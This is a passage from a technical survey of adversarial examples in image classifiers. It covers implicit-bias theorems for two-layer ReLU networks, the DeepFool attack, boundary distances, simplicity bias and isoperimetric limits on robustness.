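A unit's input is exactly 1 at its own example and −1 or lower at every other example, so the unit is on only at its own example. Each weight vector has length 2/((1 − c)√d), so moving an example by (1 − c)√d/4 changes the input of any unit by at most ½. The example's own unit stays on, all the others stay off, and the label doesn't change.

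For d = 10,000 and c = 0.1, this guarantees a distance of at least 22.5 from the boundary. The guarantee is conservative, since the same calculation shows that no perturbation smaller than 45 changes the label. Two examples with different labels are at least 134 apart, and if they are exactly 134 apart, no classifier can keep both more than 67 from the boundary.

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an even simpler dataset, in which the d examples lie along the d coordinate axes and half of them have each label. Here c = 0, and for d = 10,000 the robust network's boundary is 50 away from every example. If all its hidden weights are halved and its biases are set to zero, the network still gives every example a score of exactly +1 or −1. But at each example, the other 9,999 units are now at their threshold instead of well below it.

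Suppose we add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates of a positive example that belong to negative examples. Each negative unit lowers the score by 0.0004, and together they lower it by 2, from +1 to −1. This change has an ℓ2 length of 2.83, and half of it is enough to reach the boundary, so the distance to the boundary has dropped from 50 to about 1.4.

The fragile network nevertheless has the larger parameter-space margin, because biases count towards the size of the weights. One can shift size between a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights without changing the network's output. With the split that minimizes the total size, the parameter-space margin is about 0.00005 for the robust network and 0.005 for the fragile one. The robust network is robust because its biases keep units off at other examples, but those biases greatly reduce the margin that training increases.

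### Why one small change flips every example

This fragile network is only an example, and training does not necessarily produce it. The main theorem covers every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions, whatever its width and initial weights.

Under these conditions, each hidden unit's weight vector is a linear combination of training examples, and its bias is the sum of the coefficients. At a training example x, that example's coefficient therefore contributes d times as much to the unit's input through the weights as through the bias, because x·x = d. Biases this small cannot keep a unit's input far below its threshold at the other examples.

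Moving a positive example in the direction −Σ yᵢxᵢ takes it away from all the positive examples and towards all the negative ones. Since the examples are nearly orthogonal, this lowers the input of every unit that adds to the score and raises the input of every unit that subtracts from it. A short move brings all the subtracting units up to their thresholds. Beyond that, their combined output grows quickly, because these units have to be strong enough to give every negative example a score of −1. The score of the positive example drops from +1 to −1 or lower.

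The change needed is small for the same reason that 10,000 weak coordinates could overturn a linear classifier. It consists of m nearly orthogonal pieces, one per training example. Their effects on the score add up in proportion to m, but their combined length grows only like √m. If q is the share of examples in the smaller class, the length is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{q^2 m}}.$$

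Vardi and colleagues also write c for this share, but it is unrelated to the c that bounds the inner products. With balanced classes, bounded inner products and m proportional to d, the length stays constant as d grows, while the robust network's distance grows like √d.

Adding a single vector to the negative training examples and subtracting it from the positive ones flips the network's classification of all of them. The vector depends only on the training data, so it also works against any other two-layer network that satisfies the KKT conditions on the same data. Similarly, a single change can make a real image classifier misclassify many images, and changes made for one classifier often work against another.

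The theorem applies only when the number of examples is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different examples. For d = 10,000, this allows 3,333 examples if they are exactly orthogonal, but only three if inner products can be as large as 1,000, as in the c = 0.1 case above. An extension permits datasets of any size, but then the conditions apply to the examples with the smallest score margin.

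The proof's constants are also large. For 3,333 orthogonal examples in two equal classes, it bounds the size of the shared change by about 88, which is more than the distance of √d/4 that the robust network guarantees. If the number of examples stays at a third of d, the bound remains near 88 as d grows, and √d/4 exceeds it only above about d = 125,000. At realistic dimensions, the argument therefore depends on experiments.

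Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points with d coordinates, where d ranged from 100 to 1,000, until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. The number of examples ranged from √d up to d^1.5, which is far more than the theorem allows for random points. In the larger datasets, at least 92% of the examples had a score margin within 10% of the smallest, and a single shared change much shorter than √d flipped the predicted class of all of these examples. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

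### Clustered data and averaged features

If a network is fragile only on a small training set, the cause might be too few examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) ruled out this explanation in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* by studying fresh test points and allowing very large training sets. Their data come from k clusters, each with one label. The cluster centres are nearly orthogonal and lie at distance √d from the origin, and the points scatter randomly around them.

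A network with one hidden unit per cluster labels almost all fresh points correctly and keeps the boundary more than √d/8 away from them. Networks that satisfy the KKT conditions also label almost all fresh points correctly if the training set is large enough to include every cluster. But a shared perturbation with length of order √(d/(q²k)), where q is now the share of clusters in the smaller class, flips the labels these networks give to almost all of the points. With balanced classes, the points are therefore closer to the trained network's boundary than to the robust network's by a factor of order √k.

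Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example fails only after a change of order √d, so the data do not explain the trained network's lack of robustness. They compare the trained network to a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of all the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. This classifier is sensitive to changes in all k directions at once, whereas the robust network reacts only to the direction of the cluster that the point belongs to.

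These results describe the limit of infinitely long training, and the logarithmic rates above suggest that real training stops well short of it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Feature Averaging* that the weakness appears much earlier. They studied ordinary gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network with small starting weights, fixed output weights and exactly orthogonal cluster centres. After a finite number of steps, the weights of each hidden unit are close to a multiple of the average of the positive centres if the unit adds to the score, or of the negative centres if it subtracts from it. Clean accuracy is then almost perfect, but robust accuracy is almost zero at a radius of order √(d/k). The proof requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, but a simulation with ten clusters and only 3,072 coordinates showed the same averaging.

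More detailed labels remove the problem in this setting. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict each point's cluster, then subtracted the total predicted probability of the negative clusters from that of the positive ones. Each hidden unit now aligned with a single cluster centre, and the distance to the boundary rose to order √d, the best possible up to a constant factor. The labels alone don't guarantee this, since Li and colleagues also constructed a network that identifies every cluster correctly and is still fragile. The tendencies of gradient descent also contribute to the robustness here.

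The effect also appeared in deep networks. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, to tell odd from even digits on MNIST and to separate two groups of five classes on CIFAR-10. Training on all ten labels and then merging the outputs gave higher robust accuracy against ℓ2 attacks than training on the two merged labels. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already train on ten labels, though, and are still easy to fool. Li and colleagues conjecture that each of those classes may also contain many distinct features that a network averages.

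### A different activation function

The averaging depends on the ReLU as well as on gradient descent. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the clustered data and replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version. For an input x and a unit with weight vector w, its output is

$$\frac{\left([w \cdot x]_+\right)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU's output by the cosine of the angle between x and w, raised to the power p − 1, so a unit responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights. Early in training, when the weights are still tiny, every example that activates a unit with p = 1 has equal influence on its direction, so the unit turns towards the class average. With p = 3, the examples nearest in angle to the unit's weights have the most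 influence, so the unit tends to align with a single cluster.

Min and Vidal place the K cluster centres at distance 1 from the origin, at right angles to each other. They analyse two classifiers, one built from the class averages with ordinary ReLUs and one with a polynomial unit for each cluster. When the clusters are tight or the dimension is high, the averaging classifier fails at an ℓ2 radius just above 1/√K (0.1 for 100 clusters), while the polynomial classifier withstands nearly every change up to about √2/2, or 0.71, for any exponent p of at least 2. This is the best possible distance because it is half the distance between two centres.

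Raising the output to a power also removes the advantage of spreading a change over many directions. Suppose an attacker divides a change of length s equally among n orthogonal directions, so that each gets s/√n. If each direction adds to the output in proportion to its share, the total effect is n × s/√n = s√n, which grows with n. If each adds the cube of its share, the total is n × (s/√n)³ = s³/√n, which shrinks as n grows. The attacker then does best by moving the input toward a single cluster of the other class, and has to move it about halfway there.

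In their 2024 paper, Min and Vidal proved these distances only for the two constructed classifiers. They conjectured that gradient flow from small starting weights finds these classifiers, for p = 1 and for a range of powers starting at 3. They supported the conjecture with a partial analysis of early training and with simulations on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. Li and colleagues have since proved the ReLU case (p = 1) in a slightly different setting. According to Smorodinsky and colleagues, Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow finds robust polynomial networks on clustered data, but did not bound the number of steps ordinary gradient descent would need.

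On MNIST, with digits labelled odd or even, two-layer networks with a higher p withstood ℓ∞ attacks better and were slightly more accurate on clean images. But their hidden units did not learn individual digits, so the neat separation of clusters in the theory cannot fully explain these results. Min and Vidal suspect that a higher p keeps the hidden units' responses to different images more varied.

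Lyu and Li's theorem on the parameter-space margin holds at any depth, but all the theorems here about distance to the boundary concern two-layer networks trained by plain gradient descent or gradient flow. Smorodinsky and colleagues caution that adaptive optimizers such as Adam tend toward different solutions, so the favourable guarantees may not hold for them.

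## How close the boundary lies in ordinary image classifiers

An attack that changes the label gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, but the bound is useful only if the attack searches for the shortest change that works.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built such an attack from the distance formula for linear classifiers. Take two classes and a score f that is positive for one label and negative for the other. At the image x, DeepFool replaces f with the linear function that has the same value and the same gradient there. The boundary of this linear function is |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖₂ away, and the shortest step to it is

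$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x).$$

The real score is not linear, so this step usually ends near the boundary but not on it. DeepFool recomputes the score and its gradient at the new point, takes another step, and repeats until the label changes. It then adds up the steps and lengthens the total by 2% to make sure the altered input is on the far side of the boundary.

With more than two classes, DeepFool makes this estimate for every other class, using the difference between that class's score and the predicted class's score, and steps towards the nearest boundary. For ℓ∞ changes, it divides by the gradient's ℓ1 norm, the dual of ℓ∞, and moves every coordinate by the same amount. It usually needed fewer than three rounds on the networks in the paper.

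The length of DeepFool's total change to the input is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because DeepFool follows the slope at each point and doesn't check for a shorter route. Suppose the input is a single number x and the score is 4 − x², which is zero at −2 and 2. From x = 1, the nearest boundary point is 1 away. The score at x = 1 is 3 and its slope is −2, so the linear estimate of the distance is 1.5. DeepFool moves to 2.5, where the score is negative, and stops with an answer 50% too large.

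The table shows some of the 2015 results. Each distance is the ℓ2 length of the change divided by the ℓ2 length of the image, averaged over images. The last column gives this distance for the fast gradient sign method, using the smallest ε that made the classifier mislabel 90% of the images. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network and data | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign |
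|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 20% | 100% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 2.3% | 12% |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.27% | 3.5% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.19% | 4.7% |

The average ℓ∞ change for the CIFAR-10 network in the table was 0.8% of the image's largest pixel value. For an image whose largest value is 255, that is about 2 intensity levels, a quarter of the usual radius of 8.

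The gap between the last two columns shows how much a distance estimate depends on the attack. The choice of attack can also distort comparisons between networks. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network further on fast gradient sign examples, estimates from the fast gradient sign method exaggerated the effect on robustness and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

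The networks in the table are long out of date, but later measurements are similar. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attacked two standard ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, and found small perturbations that changed the label for 94% and 97% of the validation images, respectively.

### How the distance changes during training

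In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to track the distance from images to the decision boundary during standard training. Their main example is a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on FASHION-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. After every epoch, they averaged the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances over 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images.

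Before training, the boundary was very close to the images, and it moved much further away during the first epoch. After that both averages fell, quickly at first and then more slowly. The classification error was also falling, so the network became less robust as it became more accurate. The results did not differ significantly between training and test images.

The distance shrank even while the test error was still improving, so overfitting does not explain it. The network was also large enough to do better, because the same architecture kept the boundary further out when Mickisch and colleagues used adversarial training. They traced part of the shrinkage to cross-entropy, which penalizes mistakes. Training therefore moves the boundary towards misclassified images until it passes them, and an image that has only just become correct is still right beside it. Misclassified images were much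 closer to the boundary than correct ones, but the correctly classified images also drifted closer as a group, by more than the newly correct images could explain.

Lyu and Li saw the opposite trend on MNIST, but their theorem covers only networks that already label every training example correctly, and the FASHION-MNIST network was still making mistakes after 40 epochs. This may not fully explain the difference, since Mickisch and colleagues also saw a slight decline on MNIST in a network with almost no errors left. The distances Mickisch and colleagues report are all upper bounds from a single attack, DeepFool. If DeepFool came closer to the true minimum as training went on, part of the decline would be an artefact. They recommend checking the results with other attacks and with proven lower bounds.

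### Why random noise rarely finds the boundary

A network can have a boundary this close and still seem stable, because random noise rarely pushes an image across it. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and at distance r, and let n be the unit vector that points straight at it. A step of length t in a unit direction v brings the image t(v·n) closer to the boundary, so the step must have length r/(v·n) to reach it. In d dimensions the squared components of v add up to 1, so a random v typically has a component of about 1/√d along n. A step in a random direction therefore has to be about √d times as long as the shortest step that reaches the boundary. This factor is √3072 ≈ 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 388 for ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels.

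Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the same rule holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They also considered an attacker who must stay within a random m-dimensional subspace but can choose the best direction inside it. The smallest successful change is then about √(d/m) times the smallest one overall. With 1% of the dimensions available, the factor is about 10, so even a tightly restricted attacker can find a small change. In one demonstration, they fooled a network with a faint pattern made up only of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in different sizes and positions.

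To test the formula, Fawzi and colleagues measured both distances for 1,000 images on each of four networks. Even with 1% of the dimensions, the measured ratio was on average only 4% to 10% above the prediction. Such close agreement is surprising because the theorem requires a very flat boundary, with a radius of curvature at least 5d/m times the distance to the image, or 500 times in this case. They could not measure the curvature directly in so many dimensions, but two-dimensional slices of the boundary looked nearly flat, except at corners where the regions of three classes meet.

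Sutton and colleagues put a bound on the chance of hitting a flat boundary by luck. If the boundary is at distance ε and the noise comes uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius δ, then

$$P(\text{label changes}) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For CIFAR-10 and noise ten times as large as the distance, this is about 1 in 10 million.

They then tried it on real networks, each trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes. Their attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random changes from a ball with a radius several times the size of the successful attack. At least one of the 2,000 changed the label for 0.17% of the images at 2 times the size, 2.6% at 5 times and 41% at 10 times. On ImageNet, where the dimension is much higher, random changes from even the largest ball changed the label for only 2.5% of the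 images with ResNet50 and 1.4% with VGG19.

The 41% is much higher than a flat boundary would produce. By the formula, 2,000 random changes at ten times the distance should succeed on at most 1 image in 5,000. Either the boundary bends towards the images in many directions, or it is closer than the attack suggested. A modest error in the measured distance would be enough for the second explanation. If the true distance were half the attack's, 2,000 random changes of this size would almost always hit a flat boundary. Such an error is possible because Sutton and colleagues measured the smallest successful change along one adversarial direction, which may not be the shortest route to the boundary.

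A test with random noise gives little information about the distance to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues, like Goodfellow and colleagues, found that noise is also a poor defence. Networks that Sutton and colleagues trained on images with large random changes lost a lot of accuracy and were not much harder to attack.

### Which directions are short

The distance to the boundary depends on the direction in which an attacker changes the input. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) began with artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction determined the label and the rest contained only noise. They trained a network with ten hidden layers until it was 100% accurate on test data. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 when changes along that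 direction were not allowed.

For photographs, nobody knows the informative directions in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used frequencies instead. The discrete cosine transform writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading (low frequencies) to detail that alternates from pixel to pixel (high frequencies). They used DeepFool to measure the distance to the boundary within one frequency band at a time. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close along low frequencies and far along high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were much more even across frequencies.

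This pattern could come from the architecture or the data. To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result. On MNIST and ImageNet, the short distances moved to the high frequencies, though not as an exact mirror image, so the data influence the pattern. The researchers also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, keeping a quarter of the wave patterns, and trained a network on them. Its boundary was far away along the missing frequencies, and it still labelled about 90% of test images correctly. The short high-frequency distances on ordinary CIFAR-10 therefore came from something in the images that helps to predict the label.

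When several features predict the label, standard training may use only one, even if using them all would put the decision boundary farther from the inputs. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses synthetic data with 50 coordinates, each of which determines the label by itself. In the first coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In each of the other 49, the two labels alternate across five separate intervals, or slabs, so a classifier needs four thresholds.

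To see which coordinates a network used, they shuffled the values of some coordinates among the examples, which removes any connection with the label. They then measured how well the network's scores ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shuffling the first coordinate lowered the result to 0.5, but shuffling all 49 slab coordinates left it at 1.0. The result was the same with 249 slab coordinates. Networks reached 100% accuracy on the slabs when the first coordinate was absent, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

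This reliance on a single coordinate reduces robustness. When a classifier averages the evidence from all d coordinates, inputs lie at an ℓ2 distance of order √d from the decision boundary, since an attacker has to change many coordinates at once. For a network that uses only the first coordinate, the distance is at most about 1, regardless of d.

Shah and colleagues found the same behaviour with real images. They stacked an MNIST digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four modern image networks scored between 0.50 and 0.53 when the digits were shuffled, and 1.00 when the photographs were shuffled. Yet the photographs were also informative, since GoogLeNet, one of the four architectures, could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

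Another dataset has ten five-slab coordinates with narrow gaps between the slabs and ten seven-slab coordinates with wide gaps. A boundary that uses only the five-slab coordinates can be at most 0.30 from the data in ℓ2, while the best boundary overall is 0.62 away. Even adversarial training did not make networks use the seven-slab coordinates. With 1,000 units per layer, the networks were fully robust up to a radius of 0.25, but at 0.30 and above training failed and left them at chance accuracy.

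### Four explanations

Besides the linear explanation, researchers have proposed several reasons why training leaves the boundary so close. Tanay and Griffin propose that the boundary tilts. If the data vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another, a flat boundary can tilt until it lies almost along the data and still separate the classes. For example, if the variances are 1 and 0.000001, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data but reduces a typical point's distance from the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

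Tanay and Griffin demonstrated this with linear support vector machines on 3s and 7s. They measured the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and the difference between the two average digits. The angle rose from about 4 degrees with the strongest penalty on the weights to 83 degrees with the weakest. Under weak penalties the training error approached zero while the test error went up, so strong tilting was a form of overfitting. In the FASHION-MNIST network, however, the boundary approached the images while the test error was still falling. The frequency measurements are also evidence against tilting as a general explanation. If it were one, the boundary should be closest along high frequencies, which account for little of the variation in photographs, but on ImageNet it is closest along low frequencies.

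Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, make the common assumption that the images of each class lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A classifier can be right everywhere on these surfaces and still be wrong just beside them. The ε-ball around an image extends off the surface in many directions that standard training does not cover. An attacker has more ways to change the label when there are more of these directions.

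This explains why the boundary can be close, but not why it is close in practice. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a rule which copies the label of the nearest training example uses the same data and is robust if the examples cover the surfaces densely enough. The low-frequency version of CIFAR-10 also fits their account poorly. Its training images had no content in three quarters of the 3,072 dimensions, yet the boundary was far away along those directions.

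*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that training first quickly brings the decision boundary close to the surface that contains the images, then slowly makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training example ends up on the correct side. The shortest way across the boundary is then straight off the surface, which would explain why adversarial changes look like static. The distances on FASHION-MNIST fit this model only loosely. The boundary did end up close to the images, but its average distance from them kept falling, whereas growing dimples should have moved it away from them later in training. This is weak evidence against the model, because an average can hide local dimples.

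Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the boundary is close because networks use features that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. The 10,000 weak coordinates in the linear example are such features. To test this, they made small adversarial changes to images so that a network assigned them to another class, then relabelled the images with that class. Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these images labelled ordinary test images much better than chance, so the small changes must have contained information about the classes. Shamir and colleagues argue that dimples can also explain this result, but their account fits less well with the frequency experiments, in which the boundary moved away from the images once the informative content was gone.

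Of the four, the fragile-features account has the most support from these experiments, but it is incomplete. It doesn't explain why the networks in the slab experiments used one feature and ignored others that would have put the boundary farther from the inputs. Nor does it fully explain the results on the stacked images. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, standard networks had a robust accuracy of at most 0.1%. Adversarially trained networks reached 98% to 99%, and according to Shah and colleagues they too relied on the digit alone. The digit was therefore a robust enough feature, but standard training still left the boundary within 0.3 of almost every image.

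## Two concentric spheres: can every input have a clear ball?

According to the explanations so far, adversarial examples arise from the way networks learn from their data. A more pessimistic view is that in thousands of dimensions any classifier's boundary runs close to almost every input, no matter how the classifier is trained. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this possibility in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using a dataset they could analyse exactly.

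Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre, and its label is the sphere it is on. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer one has radius 1.3. An input is equally likely to be on either sphere, and equally likely to be anywhere on that sphere. A classifier that compares the input's length with 1.15 never makes a mistake, and its boundary is 0.15 away from every input in ℓ2. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so no classifier can keep its boundary farther than 0.15 from every input on both spheres. Every input can therefore have a clear ball of any radius below 0.15, meaning a ball in which the classifier gives the right label everywhere.

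Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. It then labelled 20 million new points without error. To look for rare errors, they used an attack that moves a point along its sphere, so the true label cannot change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the experiment in 10 to 90 dimensions, the attack found no errors, although this doesn't prove there were none.

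### Wrong coefficients and right answers

A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Its hidden units square their inputs, and its boundary is an ellipsoid. In suitably rotated coordinates z, it assigns a point to the outer sphere when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 > 1.$$

The network classifies every point on both spheres correctly exactly when every coefficient αᵢ is between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. If a coefficient is larger than 1, the ellipsoid cuts into the inner sphere along that axis. If it is smaller than 1/1.3², part of the outer sphere lies inside the ellipsoid.

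Training on an unlimited supply of fresh points produced 500 correct coefficients. When the training set was fixed at a million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than 300 of its coefficients were wrong.

A random point's squared length is spread almost evenly over its coordinates, so its score depends mainly on the average coefficient. Suppose that 250 coefficients are 1.1 and the other 250 are 0.5. All of them are wrong, but their average is 0.8, and the chance of misclassifying a random point on either sphere is below 10⁻³⁰. Yet a typical point on the inner sphere is about 0.36 from a misclassified point. An attacker can reach it by shifting squared length into the coordinates with coefficient 1.1.

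Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from weights that produced no errors and continued standard training. The average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Cross-entropy falls as confidence on typical points rises, and rare points hardly affect it.

### Why a small error region is close to everything

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every classifier on this dataset. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong. They used an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes of a given size have the smallest surrounding region, to show that no error region of size μ is farther on average from a random point on the sphere than a cap. A cap is the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut.

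Like the components of the random directions discussed earlier, a single coordinate of a random point on a unit sphere in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, and its distribution is approximately normal. A cap that covers a share μ of the sphere therefore begins at a height of −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√d, where Φ is the normal distribution function. Most points are at a height near 0, which gives

$$\text{average distance to an error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

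For μ = 0.001 and d = 500, this is 3.09/22.4, or about 0.14. Doubling the distance would require an error rate of about 1 in 3 billion.

They compared this limit with 60 trained networks, the largest of which had eight hidden layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the limit. The first network's errors, however, were closer than its error rate required. A cap of errors at the same average distance, 0.18, would cover about 3 in 100,000 points, but the network made no errors on 10 million points from the inner sphere.

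The argument assumes that some error remains and that the data fill the sphere evenly. The limit disappears when μ is zero, as it is for the classifier that measures length. Handwritten digits aren't spread evenly, and Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contains 1% of MNIST images but lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The hypothetical region is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most. Half-spaces are also the extreme case for normally distributed data, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains.

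Isoperimetry can also apply to a network's weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional ReLU networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any constant depth. This result covers untrained networks, so it doesn't show where training can move the boundary.

### How much of the space the data fill

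Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which are points in a cube. Let U be the highest density of a class, where a uniform distribution has density 1. If a classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube, a random image of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

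$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The points with other labels fill at least half of the cube. By an isoperimetric inequality, the points within ε of them fill all but a fraction of at most e^(−2πε²)/(2πε) of the cube. A safe image must lie in the remaining part, which contains at most U times that fraction of the class's images.

For uniform data and ε = 1, at least 99.97% of the images are unsafe. A distance of 1 is small in this cube, whose diagonal is about 55 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates. But if the images of a class spread evenly over only half the range of each coordinate, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 18. Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, which raises the density much further. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that nobody can know the limit for real images without knowing their distribution.

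Like Tanay and Griffin, Shafahi and colleagues found that high dimension alone does not make classifiers vulnerable. Replacing each pixel of the MNIST digits with a b × b block raises the limit on any classifier's ℓ2 robustness by a factor of exactly b, and the ℓ2 norm of the images grows by the same factor. They also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 coordinates) with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same dimension. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U.

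For ℓ∞ changes, the formula is the same and guarantees nothing at ε = 8/255, even for uniform data. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that shows why no general guarantee is possible there. Suppose the data fill the cube evenly and the label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds ½. Then a share 2ε of the inputs, or 6.3% at ε = 8/255, lies within ℓ∞ distance ε of the boundary. If the label depends instead on whether the average of all 3,072 coordinates exceeds ½, the share is at least 91%. The inputs and the dimension are the same, but the second boundary depends a little on every coordinate.

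Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved a converse in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, for inputs scaled to fit inside a ball of radius 1. If a classifier has a robust error of at most δ at ℓ2 radius ε, then for some class, all but a share δ of that class's inputs lie in a set whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−dε). The safe inputs of a class must lie at least ε inside the region with its label, and when the dimension d is high, trimming a region by ε removes almost all of its volume. For example, a ball of radius 1 keeps only a share (1 − ε)^d of its volume.

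Concentrating each class in a small volume does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require that each class rarely fall within 2ε of the sets where the others concentrate, and they prove that a robust classifier then exists. The two spheres meet both conditions for any ε below 0.15, because they have zero volume in 500 dimensions and are 0.3 apart.

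### Classes that are far enough apart

For real images, the corresponding quantity is the class separation. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured it in ℓ∞ by exact search for four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (part of ImageNet grouped into nine classes).

| Dataset | Separation within the training set | Separation between test and training images | Usual ε |
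|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

These figures leave out a few outliers. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 SVHN training images. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, once with the label 1 and once with the label 5. In Restricted ImageNet, three images appear under both the cat and dog labels, and two others are very noisy. With the duplicates included, the separation would be zero.

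In every row the separation is more than 2ε, and this is enough for a robust classifier to exist. Let $X_i$ be the set of all possible inputs of class i, and suppose that any two of these sets are more than 2ε apart. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest set. Take an input x of class y and any point x′ within ε of it. Since x belongs to $X_y$,

$$\text{dist}(x', X_y) \le \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

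For any point z of another class j, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|x' - z\| \ge \|x - z\| - \|x - x'\| > 2\varepsilon - \varepsilon = \varepsilon.$$

So x′ is closer to $X_y$ than to any other class, and the classifier labels it y. If the separation is exactly 2ε, this still holds strictly inside the ball, but a point on its surface can be equally close to two classes.

If two inputs with different labels are less than twice the radius apart, their balls overlap. CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are at least 0.212 apart, so every training image can have a clear ball at any radius below 0.106, which is more than three times the usual ε.

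The proof assumes the sets $X_i$ are known, but a learner has only a sample from each. Suppose a new image is at distance a from the nearest training image of its own class and distance b from the nearest one of another class. Copying the label of the nearest training image is then safe only up to a radius of (b − a)/2. The separation figures give a lower limit for b but no upper limit for a, and if a is larger than b, the rule mislabels even the clean image. Adding images to a sample can also reduce its separation but never increase it.

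Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 test images as well as the training images, and its robust accuracy at ε = 0.031 was 99.99%. Networks of the same design trained without the test images stayed below 53%. An ordinary network can therefore represent a robust classifier for the test images, but training on the training images alone did not produce one.

### When classes overlap

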